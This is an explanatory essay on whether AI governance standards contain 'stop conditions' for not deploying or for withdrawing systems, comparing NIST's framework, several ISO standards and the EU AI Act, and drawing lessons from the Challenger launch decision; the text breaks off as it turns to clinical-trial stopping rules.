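# Should AI deployment standards say when not to deploy? Stop conditions, examples and objections

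## What are a governance standard and a stop condition?

An AI governance standard is a published set of rules or recommendations on how organisations should develop, release or use artificial intelligence. Standards bodies, governments and AI companies all write them. Most of the content covers good practice, such as testing a system, keeping records and training the staff who work with it. Some standards also contain stop conditions, which are stated circumstances in which an organisation must not put a system into use, or must switch off one that is already running. How much a stop condition matters depends heavily on the type of document, since the same sentence can be a prohibition enforced by fines in one and only advice in another.

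### Who writes the rules, and what follows from breaking them

Formal standards come from standards bodies. The best known internationally are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Their drafting rules, ISO/IEC (2021), define a standard as a document of rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use, established by consensus and approved by a recognised body. Following a standard is voluntary unless a statute or contract makes it binding, and under the same rules committees may not write legal requirements into a standard. A company that ignores a voluntary standard cannot claim to conform to it, and may lose a customer who wanted that claim, but it breaks no law.

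In the European Union, standards and law are more closely connected. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, sets requirements for systems in "high-risk" settings such as medical devices and education. These requirements are deliberately open-ended, according to *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024). For example, people must be able to oversee a system "effectively", and standards are supposed to spell out what that involves. Three European bodies (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) write such standards at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Once the EU's Official Journal has listed a standard, a product that complies with it gains a "presumption of conformity", according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Authorities then have to prove that the product does not meet the law. Following the standard is optional, but a company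 that doesn't must show in another way that its product complies with the law.

A law is different because legislators write it and public authorities can punish a breach. Article 1 of the AI Act, reproduced in AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), lists "prohibitions of certain AI practices" alongside the requirements for high-risk systems. Ignoring those prohibitions can bring a fine of up to €35 million or, for a company, up to 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the text reprinted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

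Governments also write policies that bind only their own agencies. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, set such a policy for the US executive branch. Agencies have to comply and report to the office on how they do so. The memorandum creates no rights or obligations for the public, so a person whom an agency wrongs by disregarding it gains no new legal claim. Such a policy can also be withdrawn quickly, as this memorandum rescinded and replaced one that the same office had issued a year earlier.

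Finally, a company can write rules for itself. Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers publish frameworks in which they commit to testing new models for dangerous abilities and having certain safeguards ready before release. The company's own managers apply the framework, and they can rewrite it. Breaking it carries no penalty in itself, though the company may lose the trust of its customers and staff. Codes of practice, such as the one for general-purpose AI that the European Commission has endorsed, fall between company promises and law. These voluntary codes help companies comply with the AI Act, but following them does not give a company the presumption of conformity that comes with harmonised standards.

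Suppose a city wants software to flag benefit claims as possible fraud. A formal standard would matter to the city only if officials adopted it or wrote it into the supplier's contract, or if a law referred to it. The AI Act would apply if the city were in the EU. The American memorandum would not apply, because it governs federal agencies. For a federal agency with the same plan, the memorandum lists detecting fraud in government services as a presumptively "high-impact" use, the category with the strictest rules. If the supplier had its own framework, that would be a promise by the supplier alone.

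### "Shall" and "should"

In a formal standard, how binding a sentence is depends on its verb. ISO/IEC use "shall" only for requirements, which are criteria that an outsider can objectively check and that users must meet to claim conformity. They use "should" for recommendations, which identify one option as particularly suitable without excluding others.

The negative forms matter most for stop conditions. "Shall not" is a prohibition. "Should not" means that the committee does not prefer a course of action but does not prohibit it. If a standard said "the organisation should not deploy the system before testing is complete", the city could switch on untested software and still truthfully claim to conform. If it said "shall not", the city could not. KAN (2015), the German commission that looks after occupational safety in standardisation, warned that a poor choice between such forms creates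 unintended room for interpretation and leaves users uncertain.

Readers can misread "must" because its meaning depends on the kind of document. In an ISO or IEC document, it refers to constraints that come from elsewhere, such as a law of nature or a national building code, and drafters may not use it in place of "shall". In Vought's memorandum, "must" is the usual word for an order.

The drafting rules also allow only requirements that somebody can verify, which excludes subjective phrases such as "sufficiently strong". "The system shall not be deployed if it is too risky" would fail for the same reason. Committees can often find something to measure when the harm is physical, but this is harder for harms such as discrimination or loss of privacy. Pouget and Zuhdi report that the people writing standards at CEN and CENELEC hesitate to say how much risk to fundamental rights is acceptable,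 because they believe they lack both the knowledge and the mandate to interpret legislation. Unless they set such a threshold, they cannot write a stop condition that depends on it.

### Deployment

Deployment means putting an AI system or model to use, and it takes four forms. A developer can use a model inside its own company, for instance to write code for its engineers. It can offer the model as an online service, such as a chatbot on a website. It can make an open-weight release, publishing the model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its outputs) so that anyone can download and run the model. Or another organisation, the deployer, can use a system in its own work, as the city would with its fraud software. The developer of that software may have no experience with benefit claims.

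Forms of deployment differ in how much control anyone keeps. The operator of an online service can shut it down in an afternoon, but a developer cannot take back model weights it has published.

Legal definitions divide the subject a little differently. In the AI Act, whose definitions appear in the European Commission's *Article 3*, a "deployer" is anyone using an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. "Putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use, so keeping a system in-house does not exempt an organisation from the Act. The boundary between testing and deploying is less clear. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or enters service, but not testing in real-world conditions. Vought, by contrast, exempts pilot projects from the memorandum's minimum safety practices if they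 are small and short and the agency's chief AI officer has certified them. A trial on live benefit claims could therefore fall under one set of rules and largely outside the other, although calling it a trial makes little difference to a claimant whose payment stops.

### Risk, safeguards and the decision to go ahead

The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. For the city, one risk is that the software flags an honest claimant. The size of that risk depends on how often this happens and how badly a stopped payment harms the household.

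Pouget and Zuhdi describe how manufacturers in established industries turn this definition into a procedure. The manufacturers identify each hazard, rate its severity (from negligible to significant, say) and its likelihood (from unlikely to very likely), and look up the combination on a grid to get a risk level. They then use a written policy to determine which levels are tolerable and which require further work.

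A safeguard is a measure that lowers a risk. In the product-safety tradition, the first choice is to remove the hazard by design, the second is to add protective guards, and the last is to give the user instructions and warnings. The city might require a caseworker to examine every flagged claim before anyone changes a payment.

*Framing Risk* (2023), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) voluntary framework for managing AI risk, defines residual risk as the risk that remains after treatment. In the city's case, this includes the risk that the software mistakes honest claimants for fraudsters and a hurried caseworker trusts it.

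Risk tolerance is an organisation's readiness to bear risk in order to achieve its objectives. A city council might accept that some honest claims will take longer to process, but not that any family will lose its rent money by mistake. Another council with the same software and test results could set a different limit.

A go/no-go decision is the formal decision whether to proceed. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) places an initial one after an organisation has studied the setting where it plans to use a system. This decision covers whether to design or develop the system as well as whether to deploy it. In the city's case, the head of the benefits office makes the decision by signing the approval or declining to.

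A stop condition differs from a go/no-go decision because it settles part of that decision in advance. An organisation can make go/no-go decisions without any stop condition. The head of the benefits office, for example, may weigh everything afresh and decide what seems best that day.

### The parts of a stop condition

A workable stop condition has a trigger, a required action and someone who decides whether the trigger has occurred. For the city, it could be: if nobody has tested the software on the city's own past claims, the benefits office does not switch it on, and the city's auditor decides whether an adequate test took place. Without a trigger, the rule is only an instruction to avoid bad systems. Without a required action, it is a warning that staff can acknowledge without acting on. If the rule names nobody to decide, the decision usually falls to the people running the project,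 who have the most to lose from a stop.

Vought's memorandum has all three parts. The trigger is a high-impact use of AI that does not comply with the minimum practices, the action is to "safely discontinue" that use, and the agency is responsible for doing so. The agency's chief AI officer may also grant a waiver, which is a recorded permission to go ahead although a condition is not met. Stop conditions can also be written as exceptions. The same memorandum directs agencies to share their custom-built AI code, including model weights, across the federal government, except where sharing would create certain identifiable risks, such as a risk to the rights or safety of the public.

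Some stop conditions are categorical bans, which rule out a use whatever the safeguards or test results. The city council would impose one if it decided that no software may end a person's benefits on suspicion of fraud, however accurate it proves to be. A conditional stop applies only until someone fixes a problem or provides the required evidence. For example, the city might bar the software until an independent reviewer has checked whether it flags some groups of claimants more often than others without good reason. If no reviewer can get the data needed for that check, the conditional stop will keep the software out of use for as long as a ban would. It still differs from a ban, because a supplier who found a way to provide the data would have a case for going ahead.

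Stop conditions also differ in when they take effect. If the city rejects the software after a failed trial, before any claim has depended on it, that is a refusal to deploy. If caseworkers have used the software for two years and the city switches it off because its errors have grown, that is a withdrawal. Withdrawal is usually harder, because the old procedure and the staff who knew it may be gone while claims keep arriving. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot withdraw the model, so any decision to stop has to come before release. The AI Act uses "withdrawal" differently, to mean keeping a system that is still in the supply chain off the market. The European Commission lists "recall" as the Act's term for taking a system back from deployers or disabling it.

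### Two positions

Vought's memorandum supports both sides of the argument over stop conditions. It directs agencies to treat AI governance as "an enabler of effective and safe innovation", and a page later orders them to stop using high-impact AI when they cannot properly reduce its risks.

Supporters of stop conditions argue that an organisation deciding case by case will too easily find reasons to proceed once it has spent money and announced a launch date. If everyone has accepted a rule beforehand, an official who has doubts can cite it instead of relying on opinion alone.

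People who want standards only to help organisations deploy well argue that an organisation knows its own circumstances, including the drawbacks of leaving things as they are, and can judge better than a distant committee whether to go ahead. They think legislators should decide on prohibitions, and that a standard full of prohibitions would delay useful systems and go out of date as the technology changed.

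## What do current standards say about not deploying?

A city deciding whether to switch on fraud-detection software could consult several general standards. Most contain some wording about stopping, ranging from a suggestion in an online guide to a legal duty. Under nearly all of them, the city or its supplier would still decide how much risk is too much.

### NIST's stop sentence

The best-known American text is the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), which NIST released in January 2023. According to NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), a 2020 statute directed the agency to produce the framework, which is voluntary and intended for organisations of every size and sector.

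The NIST AI Risk Management Framework addresses stopping mainly in a passage on prioritising risks. NIST advises that if a system presents "unacceptable negative risk levels", development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can manage the risks well enough. This applies, for example, when significant negative impacts are imminent, severe harms are actually occurring, or catastrophic risks are present.

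This is a broad conditional stop that covers development as well as use. The phrase about a safe manner matters because switching a system off abruptly can also cause harm, for instance if benefit payments run through it. But the sentence uses "should" and doesn't specify who decides that a risk has become unacceptable. Elsewhere in the framework, NIST gives executive leadership responsibility for decisions about AI risk, so the judgement would normally fall to the people who approved the project.

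Just before the stop sentence, NIST states that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance". NIST says an organisation above its limit should stop, but leaves the limit to whoever applies the framework. An organisation therefore needs a limit before it can apply the stop sentence. If a regulator or professional body has already set criteria for a sector, organisations should follow those. Otherwise they "should define reasonable risk tolerance" themselves. NIST's reason is that acceptable risk depends heavily on the context and the particular use, and tends to change as policies and norms do.

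The framework does not define "reasonable". NIST's companion Roadmap lists guidance on developing reasonable risk tolerances as a priority for future work. Until that guidance exists, two cities with very different limits can both follow the framework.

It is less clear how the three examples apply to an organisation with a very high risk tolerance. They may be only illustrations, in which case a city willing to accept severe harm could continue. Or they may set a minimum, so that risk of this kind is unacceptable whatever the city's own policy. The wording favours the second reading, because the agency presents these as cases where the risk is unacceptable and does not add "to the organisation".

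Even if the three examples were treated as a minimum, they would stop very few systems before launch. Harm can be "actually occurring" only once a system is in use, and "imminent" harm comes nearly as late. Only a catastrophic risk could clearly keep a system out of service based on a forecast, and the framework does not define catastrophic. If tests suggested that the city's software would wrongly flag one in every two hundred honest claimants, none of the three examples would obviously apply on launch day. One of them might apply a month later, after a household had lost its rent money.

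### Whether to proceed, and what else might work

The Core of NIST's framework divides risk management into four functions, called govern, map, measure and manage. Its entries describe outcomes in the present tense and are not phrased as instructions with "shall" or "should". One entry under measure comes close to a test that a system must pass before deployment. It describes an organisation that has demonstrated that the system is safe, that its residual risk does not exceed the risk tolerance, and that it can fail safely. Under manage, entry 1.1 describes a decision on whether the system achieves its purpose and whether development or deployment should proceed. NIST lets users choose which entries to use, so an organisation can adopt the framework and leave out either of these.

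The Playbook, an online companion with suggested actions for each entry, gives some of the detail. On whether to proceed, NIST's *Manage* starts from the point that AI may not be the right solution to a given problem, and describes formally weighing a system's risks against its benefits as standard practice. The suggestions are mostly about evidence, such as using test results and tracking risks over the system's life. None specifies a result that would rule out deployment. When a high-priority risk remains, the organisation can mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept it.

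Entry 2.1 covers non-AI alternatives. The Playbook suggests setting up a process for considering manual or only partly automated methods. NIST's *Map*, the Playbook page for the map function, advises identifying earlier in a project whether an alternative without AI would lead to more trustworthy outcomes. For the city, the alternative might be a random check of claims by caseworkers. The question is useful because a project team may have compared only AI products and not considered leaving the job to people.

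The comparison can also favour the software. Caseworkers miss fraud and wrongly suspect honest people, and the city needs to know how often they make these mistakes to tell whether the software would make things worse. NIST says that systems intended to replace or assist human decisions need such a baseline, but that one is hard to establish because people and machines perform the same task differently.

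These steps don't require the city to choose the better alternative. It could find that random checks would be safer, write that down, and buy the software anyway.

### Switching a system off

Entry 2.4 covers systems already in use. It describes an organisation that has assigned responsibility for overriding or deactivating a system whose performance or results are inconsistent with its intended use. The Playbook adds that such inconsistency does not always raise the risk, and then gives five situations in which NIST thinks it may be necessary to bypass, disengage or deactivate a system:

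- the system has reached the end of its lifetime;
- its risks exceed the organisation's tolerance thresholds;
- adequate safeguards are beyond the organisation's capacity;
- the safeguards that are feasible fall short of regulations, laws, norms or standards;
- monitoring detects an impending risk, and nobody can find or apply a feasible remedy in time.

Only the tolerance trigger depends directly on a limit that the organisation has chosen. The capacity trigger is easier to check. Suppose the city's safeguard is that a caseworker examines every flagged claim, but the software flags three times as many claims as the caseworkers can read. An outsider could establish from staffing records that the safeguard is beyond the city's capacity, without having to decide how much risk is acceptable. But the agency writes only that deactivation "may be necessary", so even a clear trigger doesn't require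 the organisation to deactivate the system.

The Playbook is more thorough on preparation. An organisation should keep backup systems, review in advance the incident thresholds that trigger a shutdown, preserve evidence for legal review and find the root cause afterwards. It should also set criteria for returning a repaired system to use. For the city, a backup could be a few caseworkers who stay trained in the manual procedure.

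NIST's plainest wording is in the risk tolerance entry on its map page, which suggests identifying a maximum tolerance above which the system "will not be deployed" or will have to be retired early. NIST adds that a "no-go" decision may be appropriate if the risk is prohibitively difficult to map. Not knowing the size of a risk can therefore be a reason not to deploy, although unknown risks are commonly treated as small. NIST also advises that go/no-go decisions can take account of stakeholders' feedback but should remain independent of their financial or reputational interests.

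*Framing the Risk Management Framework*, by the American privacy advocacy group EPIC, highlights these passages. It reads the map function as recommending solutions without AI when they are more trustworthy, and as recommending that companies stop or retire systems that exceed their maximum risk tolerance. That is a fair reading, but NIST tells users they may adopt as many or as few of the Playbook's suggestions as they like. The Playbook therefore has the least force of the documents discussed here, although it contains the clearest stop condition.

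An organisation could follow the framework and the Playbook in full and still deploy a dangerous system, by setting a high maximum for acceptable risk and staying under it. It would have to define and document that maximum and measure the system against it, which would at least leave a record for a journalist, a court or a new manager to examine. If the floor reading of the three examples is right, the organisation would also have to stop once severe harm was under way.

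### The profile for generative AI

In July 2024 NIST published a profile that applies the framework to generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. The profile, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), lists twelve risks that generative AI creates or worsens, including false statements presented with confidence and easier access to information about chemical or biological weapons. It then gives numbered actions, each labelled with the risks it addresses.

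Several of these actions concern stopping. One is to set minimum thresholds for performance or assurance and review them as part of the go/no-go procedure. Another is to "devise a plan to halt development or deployment" of a system that poses unacceptable negative risk. A third is to have protocols for deactivating systems when necessary. For highly capable models, the profile recommends having a test plan and a response policy before development starts, so that the organisation has decided in advance how it will react to evidence of dangerous abilities in weapons or hacking.

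These actions go further than the 2023 framework because they deal with preparation. An organisation writing a plan to halt has to consider who would give the order and which customers would lose service. However, the profile contains no thresholds of its own, so a company could set a minimum accuracy of 60 per cent for a medical chatbot, record that it reached 61 per cent, and approve it.

The profile also suggests that NIST's three examples set a floor that applies whatever an organisation's own risk tolerance. It recommends that organisations reevaluate their risk tolerances to account for unacceptable negative risk, which would make little sense if those tolerances alone determined what is unacceptable. It repeats the three examples but changes "catastrophic risks are present" to "large-scale risks could occur", which is easier to meet because the risk need not be present yet.

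NIST limited the profile to risks for which evidence existed at the time, leaving out speculative risks that might arise in more advanced systems. Models have become far more capable since mid-2024, so an organisation that relied on the profile alone would have an outdated account of the risks.

### A framework under revision

NIST is revising the framework because the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) directed it to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The revision was still in progress in late 2026, and NIST planned to update the Playbook afterward. The 2023 text remains available, and NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page lists further work based on it, including an April 2026 concept note for a profile on AI in critical infrastructure.

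None of the three deletions changes the stop sentence itself, but they could affect what it applies to. In the generative AI profile, one label on the plan to halt is "information integrity", the profile's heading for false and misleading content spread on a large scale. If the revision extends to the profile and removes that heading, the plan to halt would formally cover fewer harms.

Business groups have mostly defended the framework. In February 2026 the American Bankers Association, the Business Software Alliance and seven other associations wrote to the Commerce Department, praising the framework as "robust, flexible, voluntary and risk-based" and urging the department to keep its core structure (*ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework*, ABA Banking Journal, 2026). Companies that had invested heavily in applying the framework had an interest in continuity.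 The letter also suggests that the stop sentence constrains companies little, since the associations valued the framework for being non-prescriptive, which leaves each company to judge its own risk tolerance.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894

The international counterpart, ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, records and reviews an organisation uses to run its AI work. Its main clauses use "shall", and auditors can certify an organisation against them.

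The standard requires the organisation to set criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. The organisation must then assess its risks against those criteria, consider the possible consequences for individuals and society, and plan how to treat the risks. Designated managers must approve the plan and accept the residual risks. An annex adds controls, including one that requires the organisation to document a deployment plan and make sure that the appropriate requirements are met before release. The organisation can omit any of these controls if it records a justification.

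A certificate therefore attests to a process. An auditor could object if the city skipped its assessment or launched before meeting the requirements in its own deployment plan. But if the city had assessed the software, found a serious risk of wrongful accusations, judged that risk acceptable under its own criteria and had a manager sign off on it, the auditor would have no grounds to object under the standard. The rules for certification bodies reflect this limit by forbidding organisations to put a management-system mark on a product in a way that suggests the product itself has passed.

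ISO/IEC 23894, from the same year, is guidance on managing AI risk. It contains only recommendations, so an organisation cannot breach it. It builds on ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management, which lists ways to treat a risk. One is to avoid the risk by deciding not to start or continue the activity that causes it. Others are to keep the risk by informed decision, or to increase it to pursue an opportunity. If no treatment changes the risk enough, the advice is to record the risk and keep it under review. A stop condition would apply in this case, but the organisation is free to go ahead.

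The standards are mild partly because ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and those objectives are the organisation's own. Harm to claimants counts as a risk if the city includes their welfare among its objectives, or if the harm would lead to lawsuits and bad press. ISO/IEC 42001 partly corrects for this by requiring an assessment of the consequences for people outside the organisation, but it does not set a level of harm that would rule out deployment.

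### ISO 14971: a gate before release

Makers of medical devices work under a stricter standard, ISO 14971 (current edition 2019). It covers devices that include software, so it applies to a program that looks for tumours in scans. It defines risk in terms of harm to people, property or the environment, and its requirements apply from design through the years after sale.

The manufacturer first writes down its criteria for acceptable risk. It then identifies hazards, estimates the risk from each and reduces any risk that fails the criteria. If a residual risk still fails and further reduction is not practicable, the manufacturer may gather evidence on whether the medical benefits of the intended use outweigh it. Benefit here means an improvement in someone's health, in patient management or in public health, so expected sales do not count. If the evidence does not show that the benefits outweigh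 the risk, the risk remains unacceptable unless the manufacturer changes the device or narrows its intended use.

The manufacturer then evaluates all the residual risks together, since several small ones can add up to a large one. Before commercial release, it must carry out a review to ensure, among other things, that the overall residual risk is acceptable. The standard uses "shall" for this requirement, so a company that sold the tumour program after a failed review would not conform.

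This is a real stop condition, and the manufacturer knows what kind of evidence would change the decision, which the NIST framework leaves vague. Narrowing the program's use is also practical. A program that performs badly on children's scans might still pass the review if the company restricted it to adults.

ISO 14971 sets no numerical limits on acceptable risk. The manufacturer sets the criteria, but must base them on the applicable regulations and take account of the state of the art and the known concerns of those affected. A manufacturer could comply fully and still release a device that kills some patients. For certain treatments that would be the right decision, because untreated patients would fare worse. The standard alone might not prevent self-serving criteria, but an outside body usually examines the manufacturer's file before a riskier device is sold. The standard is voluntary,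 and much of its practical force comes from regulators in the United States and the EU, who recognise it as a way to show compliance.

### Article 9 of the EU AI Act

Article 5 of the AI Act bans certain practices outright. Article 9 allows high-risk AI systems on the market if the provider runs a risk management process throughout the system's life. The provider is the developer or the company that sells the system under its own name.

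The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. It must then adopt measures such that the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable". It must also test the system before sale, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance. A provider that cannot honestly judge the risk acceptable has not met the requirement and may not lawfully put the system on the market. The article contains a stop condition, although the words "do not deploy" do not appear in it.

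The weak point is the phrase "is judged", which leaves open who judges. In practice the provider judges first, and for most stand-alone high-risk uses, including decisions about public benefits, it checks its own conformity with no outside assessor. The article also covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. Read literally, it leaves out risks that no design choice can reduce, where the case for stopping might be strongest.

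A provider could therefore comply with the Act and still sell a dangerous system. Article 82 covers this case. If a market surveillance authority finds that a high-risk system complies with the Act but still presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the authority must require the company to remove that risk. If the city, as deployer, had reason to think that using the software according to its instructions created such a risk, it would also have to suspend the use and inform the provider and the authority. None of the international standards gives an outsider a similar power to overrule the organisation's judgement.

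The harmonised standards meant to add detail to Article 9 are late. In 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver them by April 2025, but the two bodies missed the deadline. In October 2025 they opened a first draft, on quality management, for public comment, while the risk management standard was still in preparation. The delay is one reason EU legislators have postponed the high-risk requirements. The drafters could not just adopt ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894, because those standards start from risks to an organisation and the Act concerns risks to people.

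The new standard seems unlikely to set a level of acceptable risk, since Pouget and Zuhdi found its writers reluctant to do so. ISO 14971 is a precedent for leaving it out. Its European version is a harmonised standard under the EU's medical device law, but manufacturers still write their own criteria for acceptable risk. If the AI standard does the same, a provider could gain the presumption of conformity for a level of risk it chose itself.

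| Text | Stop wording | Force | Who sets the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, AI RMF 1.0 (2023) | Development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" if risk is unacceptable | Voluntary | The organisation, unless law or sector rules already do |
| NIST, Playbook | Maximum tolerance above which a system "will not be deployed" | Voluntary suggestions | The organisation |
| NIST, generative AI profile (2024) | Approval thresholds and a plan to halt | Voluntary | The organisation |
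| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | None explicit; managers must accept the residual risk | Voluntary, open to certification | The organisation |
| ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) | Not starting the activity is one option | Voluntary guidance | The organisation |
| ISO 14971 (2019) | Overall residual risk must be acceptable before commercial release | Voluntary, but regulators recognise it | The manufacturer, within the regulations |
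| AI Act, Article 9 | Residual risk must be "judged to be acceptable" | EU law for high-risk systems, not yet applicable | The provider first; authorities can intervene |

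## Why write stop conditions down before the decision?

NIST and ISO mostly leave organisations to decide how much risk is too much, but when they decide also matters. A city could set its limit on wrongful fraud accusations a year before the software is ready, or on the afternoon before launch, when it has the test results. The argument for deciding early is that people judge a limit differently once they know what they would lose by keeping to it. By launch day, the money the city has spent on the software is a sunk cost, meaning it is gone whatever the city decides. It shouldn't affect the decision, but people find it hard to ignore.

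### The Challenger launch

The 1986 launch of the space shuttle Challenger is a well-documented example. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on 28 January, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals called O-rings, which closed the joints between sections of the booster rockets, had failed and let hot gas escape. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, known as the Rogers Commission, investigated how NASA had come to approve the launch.

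The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, learned that the temperature might fall to about 22°F (−6°C). On a conference call with NASA, they recommended against launching if the O-rings would be colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. On that flight, hot gas had blown past some of the O-rings. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, rejected the reasoning. Thiokol's staff then talked privately for about thirty minutes. A Thiokol executive told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the company then recommended launching.

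Mulloy told the Commission that no launch criterion for joint temperature existed, and that Thiokol was proposing to create one "on the eve of launch" after 24 successful flights without it. He feared that the new limit might ground the shuttle until April. His complaint was partly reasonable, since worried people can write a bad rule in an evening. It would have been much weaker if the rule had been written the previous summer. *Ethical Decisions*, a paper on Thiokol's part in the accident, describes events from January 1985 onward that should have stopped the flights, or at least led to a written ban on launching below 53°F.

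The lack of a written limit also affected who heard about the problem. At about 11.30 that night Mulloy told Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, that NASA might lose the boosters' parachutes because of rough weather where the recovery ships were waiting. Mulloy reported this because the weather exceeded a written launch criterion. He did not mention the long argument over the seals, because no criterion had been violated and he considered the matter settled at his own level. The weather limit was only advisory, and Aldrich chose to proceed.

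In *Theorizing disaster*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (2004) concludes that the Challenger accident resulted from mistakes rather than misconduct. She began her research believing that managers had knowingly gambled to meet a schedule, but abandoned that view after years in the archives. NASA often delayed launches, and the engineers who opposed this one had earlier obtained a two-month delay. Fifteen working engineers had joined the conference call before the launch, but the Commission called only the seven who had opposed it to testify. In the preceding years, engineers and managers had together analysed each case of O-ring damage and judged it an acceptable risk. Each successful flight then became a reason to accept similar damage the next time. Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance.

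If Vaughan is right, the pressure of the last evening explains less than the simple version suggests. Her account supports a different reason for fixing limits early. An informal limit can move a little after every success without anyone noticing how far it has gone. Writing down the limit and the reason for it makes each move visible, but doesn't prevent it. NASA had plenty of written rules, and Vaughan found that its staff had followed them. She found the same gradual slide before the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, after NASA had come to accept foam breaking off the fuel tank.

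People study Challenger because it ended badly, and nobody knows how many safe launches a 53-degree rule would have cancelled. Gas had also blown past the seals on a flight at 75°F, which is partly why NASA's managers doubted that temperature was the cause. The case is good evidence that judgement can fail when no limit exists, but weak evidence for any particular limit.

### Who has to show what

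Lund testified that Thiokol had always had to defend its readiness to fly, but that evening the roles switched. "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready," he said, and the company couldn't. He only noticed the reversal several days later. Someone on the call asked Roger Boisjoly, one of the two engineers who argued longest against launching, to quantify his concern, and he said he had no data to do so. The lack of data at low temperatures was a large part of his concern, but once the engineers had to prove danger, it counted in favour of launching.

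A written condition can assign this burden of proof beforehand. Suppose the city's limit is one wrongful flag per 200 honest claims, and the software gets through a trial of 300 honest claims without a wrongful flag. If the city stops only when somebody shows that the error rate is above the limit, the software goes live, because nobody has found an error. If the supplier has to show that the rate is below the limit, the trial is too small, because software that wrongly flags exactly one honest claim in 200 would still have about a 22 per cent chance of a clean trial (0.995 to the power of 300). To bring that chance down to 5 per cent, the supplier would need a trial of about 600 honest claims with none wrongly flagged.

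A stop condition should also state what happens when evidence is missing. Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, proposes a scheme in which regulators set minimum scores for risk, alignment with human goals, effects on third parties, human control and auditability. A system must reach every minimum. In safety-critical settings, the lower end of each score's margin of error must also reach the minimum, so uncertainty counts against approval. If required evidence is missing, the system is refused or goes to a person for review. The scheme is only a blueprint, and its risk rule shows how easily such conditions can go wrong. Saparning defines the risk score as the expected probability and severity of harm, then requires it to be above a minimum. Taken literally, this would favour dangerous systems, so the scale has to be reversed to make higher scores mean lower risk.

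Putting the burden of proof on the supplier can harm claimants if the software would make fewer mistakes than the caseworkers, because the caseworkers' extra mistakes continue while the city waits for 600 clean results. A small city might not see enough claims in several years to prove anything about very rare harms. It makes sense to ask for more proof where the harm is severe or hard to undo, such as an eviction after a stopped payment, and less where a caseworker can correct the error the same day.

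### Reviews that can refuse

A review that approves everything gives no information, but even a mediocre review is useful if the board can refuse systems and sometimes does. Suppose one in five of the systems that city departments propose is unfit for use. If the review board approves every system, that share stays the same, and a claimant learns nothing from the approval. If the board catches half of the unfit systems and wrongly rejects a tenth of the sound ones, the unfit share among approved systems falls to about one in eight.

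The number of refusals can mislead, though. A board that rarely refuses may be approving projects without real scrutiny, or it may be strict enough that teams fix or drop weak projects before submitting them. A board that often refuses may still fail to do so when it matters. NASA's process held up many launches, including Challenger's, which it delayed three times, yet the formal readiness review never stopped flights over O-ring damage. According to Vaughan, day-long arguments at the lowest of the review's four tiers had been cut to two pages and ten minutes by the top tier, and the contradictory data had been lost.

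Anyone judging an AI ethics board or impact assessment therefore needs to know how many projects it blocked, how many projects teams changed or withdrew because of the review, and whether unfavourable test results reached the people deciding. Written conditions make it easier to count the projects changed or withdrawn, since the record can show which condition a project failed. Studies of AI systems that public bodies later cancelled provide some of this evidence, although a cancellation after launch often means that an earlier review let the system through.

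### Records and objectors

Written conditions also give auditors something to check. In July 1985, after engineers found a badly eroded seal, NASA placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters. Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row, and the Rogers Commission found that the two highest levels of shuttle management did not know. Commission members thought the waivers showed that he had ignored a rule. Vaughan found that a launch constraint at NASA required an extra review before each flight but did not halt flights, and that a waiver was a record signed after that review. The paperwork let investigators trace who had accepted the risk, but they misread it because the word "constraint" suggested a stop. Auditors need to know exactly what action a condition requires, as well as what exceptions were made.

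Written conditions can also help staff who object. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, went over their evidence again during Thiokol's private discussion and gave up when they saw they were not getting through. With a written 53-degree criterion, they could have pointed to the weather forecast, and a manager who wanted to launch would have had to sign an exception. Mulloy's six waivers suggest that a signature is not much of an obstacle by itself, so it matters who has to sign and who gets a copy.

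A list of conditions can also work against an objector whose concern is not on it. Mulloy defended his silence to Aldrich partly by saying that nobody had violated a launch criterion. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, had said he understood the motor to be qualified only down to 40°F. Mulloy replied that this limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F. McDonald thought this was absurd, because so much propellant would cool by only a few degrees even after hours of extreme cold. A member of the launch staff who had measured 19°F on part of a booster told the Commission that no requirement covered the temperature there. Stop conditions therefore need a general provision that lets staff call a halt over a danger nobody foresaw.

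### Stopping rules in clinical trials

Medical researchers have developed the most detailed advance rules for when to stop. In a typical drug trial, some patients receive a new treatment and others a comparison treatment, and results accumulate over months or years. If the new treatment is clearly better or clearly harmful, continuing the trial is unfair to some of the patients. If researchers stop too soon, they may recommend a useless drug because early results looked good by chance.

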